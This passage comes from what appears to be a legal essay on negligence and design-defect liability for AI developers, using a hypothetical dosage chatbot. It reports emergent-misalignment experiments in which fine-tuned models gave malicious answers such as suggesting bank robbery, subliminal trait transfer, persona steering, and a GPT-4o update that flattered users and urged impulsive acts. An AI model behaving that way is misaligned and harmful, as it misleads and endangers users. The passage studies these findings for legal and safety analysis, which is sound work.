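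Newer work has reduced this remainder without removing it. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) scored four kinds of transcoder on 100 prompts. The best had a replacement score of 0.617, so about 62% of the influence from prompt to output ran through labelled features all the way. It scored 0.902 on completeness, a more lenient score that measures how much of the input to each important node comes from something other than an error term. An account with such scores could be very useful to an engineer, but the cause of the dangerous dose might lie in the 38% of influence that did not run entirely through labelled features.

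Even a graph without errors might not be the only one that fits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. A system copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. An expert who disables B finds that A alone explains the output perfectly, and one who disables A finds the same for B. Both are right, and preferring the smallest explanation doesn't decide between them. The but-for test fails for a similar reason when two fires were each sufficient to cause the damage. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found the same problem in small networks trained to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many different parts of a network could each perform the whole task, and each part could be interpreted in several ways.

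Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested how often two competent analysts would disagree in practice, using GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The model's task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Mahale varied seven choices in the analysis, using only options from published software, and turned each resulting circuit into the kind of statement that EU law requires in a high-risk system's technical documentation. Of the 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a statement. Two of these statements picked at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour mainly to the model's early layers, and the second most common attributed it to the late layers.

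Some of the disagreement was only about the circuit's size. When size was held fixed and only location could differ, 27% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38% for random circuits of the same size. So the circuits contain real information, but a court that heard from only one analyst could not tell how much the result depended on that analyst's settings. Mahale studied one small model and one task, and the results could be better or worse for larger models.

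### Narrow training with broad effects

Training data may be easier to examine than the model itself, because a company can describe the data in ordinary language. But two lines of experiments show that even a careful reader of the data could be badly wrong about what a model would learn from it.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which it answered requests for code with insecure code. None of the examples mentioned the flaws or expressed a wish to harm anyone. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, put the rate at roughly 20% of responses for GPT-4o and about 50% for the later GPT-4.1.

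Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, using bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each field, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, and tested the fine-tuned models on 44 unrelated prompts. A model that had learned wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Correct advice had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly worse effect than obviously wrong advice, so a company that relies on people to spot bad examples may miss the more harmful ones. When the team mixed good and bad data, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, while for code it took 75% bad data.

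A developer who finds insecure code or wrong health advice in its fine-tuning data has warning of similar faults in the model's output, but not of other kinds of harm. The dosage company might accept a few errors in its data because it expected only a few more errors about medicines, and get a chatbot that also recommended crimes.

The data alone doesn't determine the result either. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on the same 6,000 examples of insecure code in two ways. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves them unchanged and trains a small addition, which takes less computation. LoRA produced misaligned answers 3.4% of the time and full fine-tuning only 0.3%, about the same as a model trained on secure code. The random seed also mattered, since one of five LoRA runs showed no clear effect. But when the training data was openly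 bad medical advice, full fine-tuning produced misaligned answers about 22% of the time, so one can't simply recommend full fine-tuning as the safe method.

The form of the training text also affects whether a model becomes misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the kind of content linked to misaligned behaviour and found recurring stories about villains, domination and "harmful agency". Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on the same content did once a language model had rewritten it as questions and answers. The starting model also has an influence. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's activations from before the harmful training to partly predict which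 questions would draw bad answers afterwards.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered, the training data looks harmless, unlike the insecure code. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every output that contains anything besides numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student never receives the instruction, but it may acquire the preference.

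Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, using 10,000 number lists per animal. Before training, 8.9% of a Qwen model's answers to varied questions about its favourite animal mentioned a wolf. After training on lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves, up to 50.4% did. "Lists of three-digit numbers" is a complete and accurate plain description of the data, but it would not have suggested this change.

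But the effect is fragile. It disappeared with full fine-tuning and when the LoRA addition was too small or too large. It also depended on the system prompt. The 50.4% figure comes from students that had the standard Qwen prompt in both training and testing. Without that prompt in testing, the figure fell to 12.9%. When the researchers replaced "Qwen" with "Claude" in the prompt throughout, it rose as high as 75.8%. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, another open model, and conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on a trait.

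This makes a company less likely to pass on a dangerous trait by accident. It also makes the effect harder to foresee, since it can depend on the size of an add-on or a single name in a prompt. Anyone could detect the wolf preference by asking the model about animals, but nothing in the data would give them a reason to ask.

### Single directions that control a trait

The best evidence against the pessimistic view comes from the same experiments. To find out what had changed inside the misaligned models, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the harmful fine-tuning. They tested each by steering, which adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations as it generates text. Ten features affected misalignment especially strongly. The strongest responded to toxic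 speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better.

The feature was also useful for detection. Its activity perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones in the experiments. It rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the ordinary tests, which question the model, found any misalignment.

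Their explanation is that a model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of characters, including nasty ones. Insecure code and bad advice are what a nasty character would produce, so fine-tuning on them strengthens the whole character, including its other habits. A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that the harmful training also weakened features linked to the normal assistant. Restoring just one of them brought misalignment below 1% without making the answers incoherent.

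Vetter and colleagues found similar features in four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, one feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Random features with similarly large changes in activity did almost nothing, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the result. But four-fifths of the promising candidates failed to produce misalignment, and the size of a feature's change in activity did not predict how well it would steer the model. Some features that caused misalignment could not correct it.

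Researchers can also find such directions without an autoencoder. They extract a "persona vector" for evil by asking a model to answer a set of questions once as an evil character and once as a harmless one, averaging its activations over each set of answers, and subtracting one average from the other. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), researchers used such vectors for evil, flattery and hallucination to predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning caused. Anthropic reports that in several open models, a single direction tracks how closely the model keeps to the role of a helpful assistant.

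These directions can persist through training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, followed them through the training of the open model OLMo-3-7B and found the first usable ones after 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished chatbot. But traits differed a lot. The vector for evil reached full strength early, while the one for humour barely worked even at the end of pretraining.

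A few learned features sometimes do account for a broad behaviour, but the successes share some favourable conditions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they already knew which misbehaviour to look for, that an automatic grader could easily recognise it, and that they compared models before and after a brief round of training. A conspicuous change in a model's behaviour is probably among the easiest things to find this way.

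An occasional wrong dose is much less conspicuous, because it may read exactly like a correct answer. The hallucination vector is the closest match, since some wrong doses are invented. But a model may also repeat a mistake from its training text, or give the adult dose because it missed that the patient was a child. These errors could have different internal causes.

### How complete an explanation has to be

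Developers can often fix a behaviour without fully explaining it. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misalignment to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, worked nearly as well. Neither fix required knowing about the toxic persona. The length cap for the companion chatbot would also work without knowing why fiction and distress are dangerous together.

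Even for detection, a full account of the model may be unnecessary. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* cites work in which logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical classifiers, recognised concepts in a model's activations better than autoencoder features did. Logistic regression needs labelled examples, so it only helps people who already know what they are looking for, as they usually do after an injury.

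An incomplete explanation becomes risky when someone uses it to predict the effect of an untested change. Drake and Eberstadt extracted a misalignment direction from Qwen2.5-32B. When they removed it from a misaligned model, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 21% to 10%, so the direction was a cause of the misalignment, but about half of the problem remained. They also tried to prevent misalignment by steering the model away from the direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Misalignment instead rose from about 19% to 28%, and in a smaller model from about 24% to 50%. Steering along random directions caused no such increase.

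An engineer who knew only the first result would have had good reason to expect the opposite. If the dosage claimant's expert found a direction behind the dangerous answers, the company could fairly reply that steering against that direction during training might have made those answers more common. The expert would have to run the training to find out whether it did.

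## Judging due care when the system cannot be explained

A jury can decide whether the dosage company was careful even if no expert finds out why the model produced the dangerous dose, because negligence depends on the company's conduct. Choi (2024) writes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that a court would examine whether an AI system's creators took enough care in designing, testing, deploying and maintaining it. The claimant can therefore ask how the company chose its training data, how many medicine questions it tested before release, what it told users, whether anyone read their complaints, and who decided that 4 dangerous answers in 10,000 were few enough.

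Emails, test reports and testimony can answer those questions. Ramakrishnan cites the lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager whom ChatGPT allegedly encouraged to kill himself. The complaint alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly, including on users' mental health. Jurors could decide which account to believe without knowing anything about the model's weights.

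*Deconstructing Design Decisions* (Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar, 2024) adds that a black box is the result of choices. Programmers build large systems out of components that other people can use without looking inside, a technique called abstraction. Whoever sets a component's boundary also decides, in effect, what its users can ignore. Courts already question such decisions in product liability cases, but they may overlook them when the technology seems incidental. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult a proprietary program that scores defendants' risk, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court paid little attention to how the makers had built the program. A court could give a chatbot's design just as little attention, though an injured claimant has every reason to bring up the company's choices.

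### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to define how much care is enough comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), in which a barge broke away from a pier in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). It is careless to omit a precaution if

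B < P × L

Most precautions only reduce a risk, so the right-hand side should be the expected harm the precaution prevents. The dosage chatbot has 5 million conversations about medicine a year, 1% of its dangerous answers lead to an injury, and an injury costs $500,000.

| Per year | As released | With output filter | With extra fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers | 2,000 | 1,500 | 500 |
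| Injuries | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Injuries averted | – | 5 | 15 |
| Value of the harm averted | – | $2.5 million | $7.5 million |

The company should have added the filter if it cost less than $2.5 million a year, and done the fine-tuning if that cost less than $7.5 million a year.

The burden includes any loss of usefulness. If the filter wrongly blocked 1% of harmless answers, about 50,000 people a year would lose a useful reply. Valuing each lost reply at $10 would add $500,000 a year to the cost of the filter.

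The value of a precaution also depends on what else the company does. Suppose fine-tuning removes three-quarters of the dangerous answers and the filter then catches a quarter of the rest. Fine-tuning leaves 5 injuries, and the filter averts 1.25 of them, worth $625,000. A filter that costs $1 million a year would then cost more than it saves for a company that had fine-tuned its model, though it would still be a required precaution for a company that had done nothing else. The company in the example did neither, so the claimant can rely on whichever measure is easier to prove.

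Jurors seldom see the formula. Under California's standard instruction, they decide what a reasonably careful person would have done. But Fathom, an AI governance advocacy group, lists the same factors when it explains how courts define reasonableness: the likelihood of the harm, its severity, and the burden of further precautions. None of these factors requires an explanation of how the model works.

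### When the risk is only an estimate

The company did not know these figures for certain when it released the chatbot. Suppose it had tested 10,000 medicine conversations and found 4 dangerous answers. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1 to 10 in 10,000. A filter that catches a quarter of the dangerous answers would then prevent between $0.6 million and $6.3 million in harm a year. If the filter costs $2 million a year, the company can't tell from this test whether to buy it. If a test a hundred times as large found 400 dangerous answers in a million conversations, the range would shrink to roughly $2.3–2.8 million, and the filter would clearly be worth its price.

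The share of dangerous answers that injure someone is harder to estimate, because it depends on what people do after reading the answers. If the share is 0.5% rather than 1%, the filter averts only $1.25 million of harm and fails the test, while at 2% it averts $5 million. A company can't escape liability just by pointing to this uncertainty, since a careful company would still have made its best estimate and acted on it.

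The problem is much worse for very rare catastrophes. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and cuts the chance of that damage from 2% to 1%. An advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. The next table compares each programme with the next cheaper option, first at these probabilities and then at probabilities a hundred times lower.

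| Step | Extra cost | Expected harm averted | If every probability is 100 times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme to basic | $10 million | $2 billion | $20 million |
| Basic to advanced | $40 million | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Advanced to comprehensive | $150 million | $800 million | $8 million |

Even the last step is worth more than five times its cost at the original probabilities, but only the basic programme is worth buying at the lower ones. Experts could well disagree by a factor of a hundred about the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and there are no past cases to count that would settle the matter. An explanation of how the model works would help here, because it could show whether the model was capable of the harm. The dosage claimant needs such an explanation less, because the chatbot has already given thousands of dangerous answers.

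### Errors that nobody could have foreseen

Selbst doubts that negligence law can handle AI errors. He is concerned with people who use AI tools, such as a doctor who relies on a program's advice about whether to give a patient a drug. Such tools are valuable partly because they find patterns people can't see. For the same reason, the doctor may be unable to tell an inspired recommendation from a mistaken one, which makes the mistakes unforeseeable for practical purposes. No theory of negligence holds people liable for harm they could not have prevented by taking more care. If unforeseeable errors become normal, Selbst argues, negligence law stops working. AI might then reduce injuries overall but leave the remaining victims without a negligence claim.

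Courts usually adapt to a new technology as people learn what careful use of it looks like. Selbst fears that corporate secrecy, the speed of AI development and differences between settings could prevent this.

Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, two scholars of tort law, worry more about the cost of trials. Writing about self-driving cars, they expected disputes over blame to give way to disputes over "esoteric, alleged engineering failures", a phrase Ramakrishnan quotes. They expected these new disputes to require expensive experts and confuse jurors.

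Selbst's argument is much weaker when applied to developers than to users, because a developer can predict how often errors will occur even when a user can't foresee a particular one. The doctor sees one recommendation at a time, while the dosage company can test thousands of conversations and estimate that its system will give about 2,000 dangerous answers a year. The company doesn't know who will receive them, but a carmaker that fits weak brakes doesn't know which of its customers will crash either.

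Abraham and Rabin's worry is stronger when a claimant challenges the engineering. If she says that the company should have mixed its training data differently, each side will hire a machine-learning expert and the jury may understand neither. She can avoid much of this by making a simpler complaint, such as that the company tested only a handful of medicine questions.

### The comparison with the human mind

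Courts have always judged accidents caused by people, although nobody can explain a human decision in terms of brain cells. Ramakrishnan borrows this comparison from the legal scholar Bryan Casey to argue against the claim that AI is too opaque for negligence law. When someone accuses an employer of careless hiring or supervision, courts look at evidence such as overall accident rates and the quality of the training. In lawsuits over car design, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, its decision to release the car and the death rate for that model.

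In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had committed fraud. The court stressed that the bank knew or should have known from his past behaviour that he might do so, and nobody had to explain his thinking. Ramakrishnan thinks there is an even stronger case for holding AI developers responsible, because they make the agent that misbehaves, whereas the bank had only hired one.

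But people are easier to predict than models. Rane points out in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that humans share a biology, many basic experiences and often a culture, which helps them guess what others will do. A juror has a fair idea of what a tired driver might do wrong. The same instincts mislead people about AI systems, which can sound sensible while lacking common sense. One of OpenAI's models recommended bank robbery after it had learned bad advice about car maintenance, which a garage owner would not expect from a mechanic who had learned some bad repair methods.

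The comparison therefore works best when someone has measured how the model behaves, so jurors don't have to guess. Jurors also need a benchmark for that measurement. An error rate of 4 in 10,000 might be lower than an overworked pharmacist's, but accepting it might still be careless if a $200,000 filter would have reduced it to 3 in 10,000.

### How specific the foreseen harm has to be

The dosage claimant will say that the company could foresee dangerous advice about medicines. The company may reply that nobody could have foreseen a tenfold overdose of this particular drug, triggered when a user typed its name in capital letters. Both statements can be true. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) expects such disputes to become important in lawsuits over autonomous agents, AI systems that act with little or no human oversight. One of Abungu's examples is an agent that controls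 household devices and starts a fire by turning on the stove while the resident is asleep.

Choi thinks existing law favours the claimant here, because it doesn't matter exactly how an injury happened if the developer should have foreseen its general nature. A developer that releases a volatile system without proper controls is probably still responsible, even if it didn't expect the details of the harm. Choi thinks the developer has a better excuse if someone else has retrained the model and substantially changed its behaviour.

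Abungu would have courts judge foreseeability by broad categories at the duty stage, so that physical injury through an agent's misalignment, malfunction or misuse would count as foreseeable. Courts would keep a detailed, case-by-case inquiry for breach and for proximate cause, the rule that excludes harms too remotely connected to the carelessness. Abungu would leave existing law unchanged where it already helps injured people.

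Abungu justifies this by arguing that developers choose opacity when they put accuracy and efficiency ahead of interpretability, and that it is not inherent in advanced AI. This is partly true, since the dosage company could have published a table of maximum doses, which anyone can check. But nobody can discuss a patient's symptoms with a table, and a company that has decided to use a language model can't simply order a transparent one that works equally well. A weaker version of the argument is that a company that chooses a technology it cannot explain knows surprises are likely. This seems a good enough reason to impose a duty of care.

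Broad categories are less help with breach, because the more specific the precaution a claimant relies on, the more specific the foresight she has to prove. Anyone can predict that a medical chatbot will sometimes be wrong, and that is a good reason to test it on medical questions before release. But a company would think to convert every question to lower case only if it had noticed the problem with capitals.

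What a company should foresee also changes as research advances. Before researchers discovered that training on insecure code can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations, a developer could hardly have guessed it. Choi would expect every developer to know the techniques in common use, but not cutting-edge findings not yet well established in practice. Because the field moves so fast, many findings will fall between these two categories, and lawyers will dispute whether a developer should have known about them.

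### The incentive not to test

Developers partly control what they can foresee, because they decide how much to test. As a result, according to Rane, the companies best placed to discover harmful behaviour currently have the least incentive to look for it. Ramakrishnan explains that lawsuits can make this worse. A test report may show a jury that the company was diligent, but it may also prove that the company knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages on top of compensation. The report may also help the claimant prove causation. Makers of toxic substances have long faced the same temptation to stay ignorant.

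In principle, courts can apply the Hand formula to a decision not to test, because a test is itself a precaution. Suppose a thorough test of the dosage chatbot costs $200,000 and the company sees a 10% chance that it will reveal a serious problem. If it does, $1 million of fine-tuning would avert $7.5 million of injuries, a net saving of $6.5 million. The test's expected value is 10% of that, or $650,000, which is more than it costs, so skipping it is careless even though the company has no particular reason to suspect a problem.

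In practice, a claimant has less evidence when the company never tested its system. She has to show what a test would have revealed and that acting on the result would have prevented her injury. Ramakrishnan gives a related example about releasing models. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can log who uses it, while one that publishes the weights cannot. After a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to prove that the attacker used the published model, so publishing the weights can carry less legal risk even though it is more dangerous. Negligence law partly offsets this, because a jury may consider publishing the weights careless in itself.

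*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) takes a more hopeful view, arguing from case studies of nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity that transparency reduces the liability of responsible developers. This is plausible for a company that acts on what it finds, because a dated report of a problem, followed by a record of the fix, is excellent evidence for the defence. The same report is disastrous for a company that released the model anyway. Regulators in nuclear energy and aviation also require extensive testing, so those industries' good habits may owe more to regulation than to the fear of lawsuits. Ramakrishnan considers American regulation of AI development too weak to have that effect.

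Rane proposes that courts and regulators presume that AI behaviour is more unpredictable than human behaviour, and that nobody should use AI where its decisions could well harm people. Developers could rebut these presumptions by publishing the full range of the model's behaviour, having independent testers examine the model on a representative sample of real uses, and releasing data and code that others can check. The second presumption is very sweeping, since it would cover most medical uses of AI, including ones that save lives. But companies could no longer protect themselves by not examining their models.

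### Releasing a model as a careless act

Suppose the company tests thoroughly, fine-tunes the model and adds the filter, but the chatbot still occasionally gives a dangerous answer that nobody knows how to prevent. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that AI agents pose to other people. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that it is not, because courts in negligence cases look for a missing precaution and do not question the decision to carry on a dangerous activity carefully. On this view, "negligence doctrine has no purchase" when a failure comes from emergent behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, because no precaution was missing.

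Weil draws on a familiar distinction in law and economics between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. A truck driver who takes a long scenic route to the grocery store endangers more pedestrians than one who drives straight there. But if he hits someone while driving carefully, few judges would let a jury hold him liable for choosing the longer route.

Ramakrishnan replies that one can describe the release of a dangerous model as too much activity or as too little care, and that the second description is more natural. Courts have also said that some activities are careless however well people perform them. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman outside the ground.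 The club won because the risk was so small, but Lord Reid remarked that people should not play cricket where they can't do so without substantial risk.

Judges sometimes refuse to hear such claims, partly out of respect for social norms, such as the norm that allows scenic drives. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable norm that allows a company to release a potentially dangerous AI system because its failures are hard to predict. In the cases he found, AI developers all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. He suspects that argument would invite punitive damages, since it amounts to admitting that the company released something it couldn't control.

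Holding a model back is clearly feasible, and Ramakrishnan gives examples from two companies. In February 2019 OpenAI released only the smallest version of its language model GPT-2, because it worried that people would misuse the larger ones. It released the full model that November. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model with exceptional hacking abilities from the public and gave it to selected organisations, including some that run critical infrastructure. In June it released a model more widely, with safeguards that pass certain questions to a less capable model.

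These decisions prove that a company can delay a release, but not that the law would have required it to. Both companies had a particular danger in mind, so their decisions are of little help to a jury considering a model that passed every test and then did something terrible.

Under the Hand formula, withholding a model can count as a precaution whose burden is the benefit that users lose. With both measures in place, the dosage chatbot would cause 3.75 injuries a year, a loss of just under $1.9 million, or about 38 cents for each of its 5 million conversations. If a typical conversation is worth more than that to the user, releasing the chatbot is reasonable.

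Ramakrishnan thus seems right that negligence law can apply to the decision to release. But Weil has identified a real gap, because a chatbot that a careful company was right to release would still injure three or four people a year, and none of them could recover in negligence. The strict liability he proposes would compensate them.

### What sets the standard

Jurors deciding what a careful developer would have done can look at what other developers do. Industry custom is useful evidence, but it doesn't settle the matter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand held a company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no reliable radios to pick up weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied such radios. Choi likewise warns that AI developers can't rely on an industry standard if the whole industry takes too few precautions.

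There may be little industry custom against which to judge due care. Kevin Frazier, to whom Weil (2025) responds in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues that AI norms are still too new for courts to rely on existing tort law. Fathom warns that jurors without technical training may have to decide whether a company chose sensible safety tests ten years earlier, and that the field may have changed so much by then that other companies learn nothing from the verdict. Choi, however, suggests that commercial developers may come to agree on good practice because they use rather similar methods. But official guidance has been vague. In its risk framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology acknowledges a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods".

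Because of this disagreement, Choi leans towards the standard that applies to doctors and lawyers. Under that standard, a professional is liable only for departing from established practice, and following a respectable minority school is enough to avoid liability. The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma has also suggested a professional standard for AI developers. Suppose half the makers of health chatbots rely on output filters and the other half on fine-tuning. Under a professional standard, a company that used either method would probably not be liable, even if it should have used both under the Hand formula. The dosage company used neither, so it would probably lose under both standards.

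A professional standard would bring developers into court to testify about their methods, which Choi counts as an advantage. But it would also let them set their own standard. Doctors number in the hundreds of thousands and have long had their own licensing and training rules, whereas only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. Ramakrishnan adds that many outside experts used to work for these companies, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to their models. A claimant may struggle to find an expert willing to testify that the custom was different from what the company says, or that the company fell short of it.

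Legislatures can set the standard instead. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety statute can count as proof of breach without further argument. Obeying the statute is good evidence of care, but the defendant can still lose. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most powerful models to have safety frameworks and to report incidents. According to the California act's findings, collective safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. These laws concentrate on catastrophes, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without human oversight, so they would hardly help someone who took the wrong dose. Another California statute, AB 316, is more useful in that case because it bars defendants from avoiding liability on the ground that the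 AI acted autonomously.

A published framework gives jurors specific commitments against which to judge a developer's conduct. If the developer promised to run a certain test before each release and then skipped it, jurors don't need an expert to see that it broke its promise. But a promise that goes beyond reasonable care does not automatically become the legal standard, and developers who expect claimants to quote their frameworks may write vaguer ones.

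Even a developer that publishes its reasoning may be unable to show that its model is safe. Suppose a company concludes in a published report that its model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Outside experts agree, but mainly because the model is not yet capable of causing one, and they doubt that the company's monitoring would detect that capability if it emerged.

A jury could count the outside review in the company's favour, since the experts agreed that the risk was low. It could also conclude that the company was relying on its model being too weak to do much damage, a precaution that becomes less effective as the model improves. A claimant's lawyer would certainly quote the experts' doubts about the monitoring, and a company that had refused an outside review would not have to answer that criticism.

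## What counts as a reasonable alternative design for a trained model

If the dosage claimant sues over the chatbot's design rather than the company's conduct, she will usually need a safer design to compare it with. Henderson and Twerski, who helped write this requirement into the 1998 Restatement, defend it in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design* as the majority position in American courts. In *Izzarelli v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company*, a case about cigarettes, Justice Zarella (2016) of the Connecticut Supreme Court wrote separately because the court's majority declined to make proof of an alternative compulsory. He reasons that jurors can compare a cracked part with the maker's plans, but when the plans themselves are in dispute, they need something else to compare them with. Otherwise they may condemn a whole product line without knowing whether anyone could have made it safer.

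### What the alternative has to achieve

Texas law defines a "safer alternative design" as one that would probably have prevented the claimant's injury, or significantly reduced the risk of it, without substantially impairing the product's usefulness. The design must also have been economically and technologically feasible when the product left the maker's control. The claimant must prove all of this, because Texas does not shift the burden of proof to the defendant as California does.

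*Genie Industries, Inc. v. Matak*, a Texas case about a portable lift, shows how closely judges may examine a proposed alternative design. Walter Matak was working 40 feet up in a church when a co-worker loosened the lift's supports to roll it with Matak still on the platform. The lift tipped over and killed him. His family's expert proposed three changes to the lift, and their lawyer added a fourth. Chief Justice Hecht found fault with all four.

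| Proposed change | Objection |
|---|---|
| The platform comes down automatically when someone releases a support | It might not have come down far enough to save Matak, and the sudden movement could startle a worker handling live wires |
| Automatic stabilising bars, as on mobile lifts | The co-worker had raised the jacks at the ends of the supports, and could still have done so |
| A chain and padlock on the jacks, with the key on the platform | The worker could throw the key down |
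| A block in place of two of the four wheels | The 1,000-pound lift would be much harder to move |

Under Texas law a claimant does not have to build the alternative design, but it must have been "capable of being developed" and must not create equal or greater dangers for other people. Hecht called the family's evidence of a safer design weak, but not so weak that the court could ignore it. The family lost because the court saw no evidence that the lift was unreasonably dangerous. Genie had sold more than 100,000 lifts of this general type, and the jury had heard of only three similar accidents.

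These objections also apply to chatbots. Software that ends a conversation at the first mention of suicide might abandon someone who needed to keep talking. A teenager can get past a simple age check by typing a false birthday, much as Matak could have thrown down the key. A filter designed to catch requests for help with crimes will probably miss a chatbot's flattery of a deluded user.

The date for judging feasibility is harder to apply to a chatbot. A lift leaves its maker's control once, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers never gives up control. A court would have to decide whether to judge feasibility at the chatbot's launch or on the day of the harmful conversation. The later date favours the claimant, because better filters may have appeared since the launch.

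### Six alternatives

A claimant can describe some alternatives to a trained model completely and others only in outline. The table lists them from easiest to hardest to specify, except for the last, withholding the model, which needs no specification.

| Alternative | What she could describe | What she would have to build or test | What could get worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer safeguard | What triggers it and what it does | The same chatbot with and without it | It blocks harmless answers or cuts off people in distress |
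| Restricted use | Which users or topics to exclude | How many people would get round the restriction | Users turn to less reliable sources |
| Earlier version | A particular saved model and its system prompt | Both versions on the same questions | Users lose newer abilities and corrections |
| Different fine-tuning run | The examples, rewards and training settings | A newly fine-tuned model, preferably several | Behaviour changes in unrelated conversations |
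| Different training data | Which documents to add or remove | A new model, trained from the beginning | The model loses useful knowledge |
| No release | The decision to withhold it | Nothing, but she must weigh what users would lose | Everyone loses the product |

Outer safeguards most resemble the alternative designs that courts already know. Selbst and colleagues describe *Rider v. Township of Freehold* (2008), in which a driver died after a utility pole broke into his BMW. The claimant's experts pointed to a gap between the front and rear subframes and a floor of thin sheet metal, and described a structure that would have kept more of the pole out. The jury awarded just under $7 million. Selbst and colleagues consider examining choices in machine learning to be essentially the same task. They are right about a filter that blocks any dose above a published maximum, because an expert can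 write out the rule and run it. But many filters are themselves trained models, and their makers can only measure what they block, not write out the rule. Early lawsuits have favoured this kind of alternative. According to the lawyers Berbari and Laws, a claim about missing age checks survived in a case against Character.AI, while claims about the chatbot's words did not.

When a proposed alternative design restricts a model's use, the parties may disagree about what the product is. The Restatement gives the example of a driver who argues that a convertible is defective because it is less safe than a full-size car. The Restatement does not allow this argument because it challenges convertibles as a category. Selbst and colleagues cite the legal scholar Alexander Lemann, who observes that claimants do better when the feature they challenge is inconspicuous and removing it barely affects the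 product's cost or function. The position of a car's fuel tank, for example, is not why people buy the car. Likewise, a general chatbot that refused to discuss doses would still be a general chatbot, but the maker of a health chatbot would surely argue that the same refusal would make it a different product, and it might.

"No release" fails as an alternative design for the same reason. It is feasible and removes the risk completely, but it gives jurors no other product to compare with the model. The objection that the model should not have been released fits better in a negligence claim, where jurors can ask whether releasing it was careless.

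### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An earlier version of the model avoids most of these difficulties because it is the same kind of product and already exists. OpenAI had such a version when it updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

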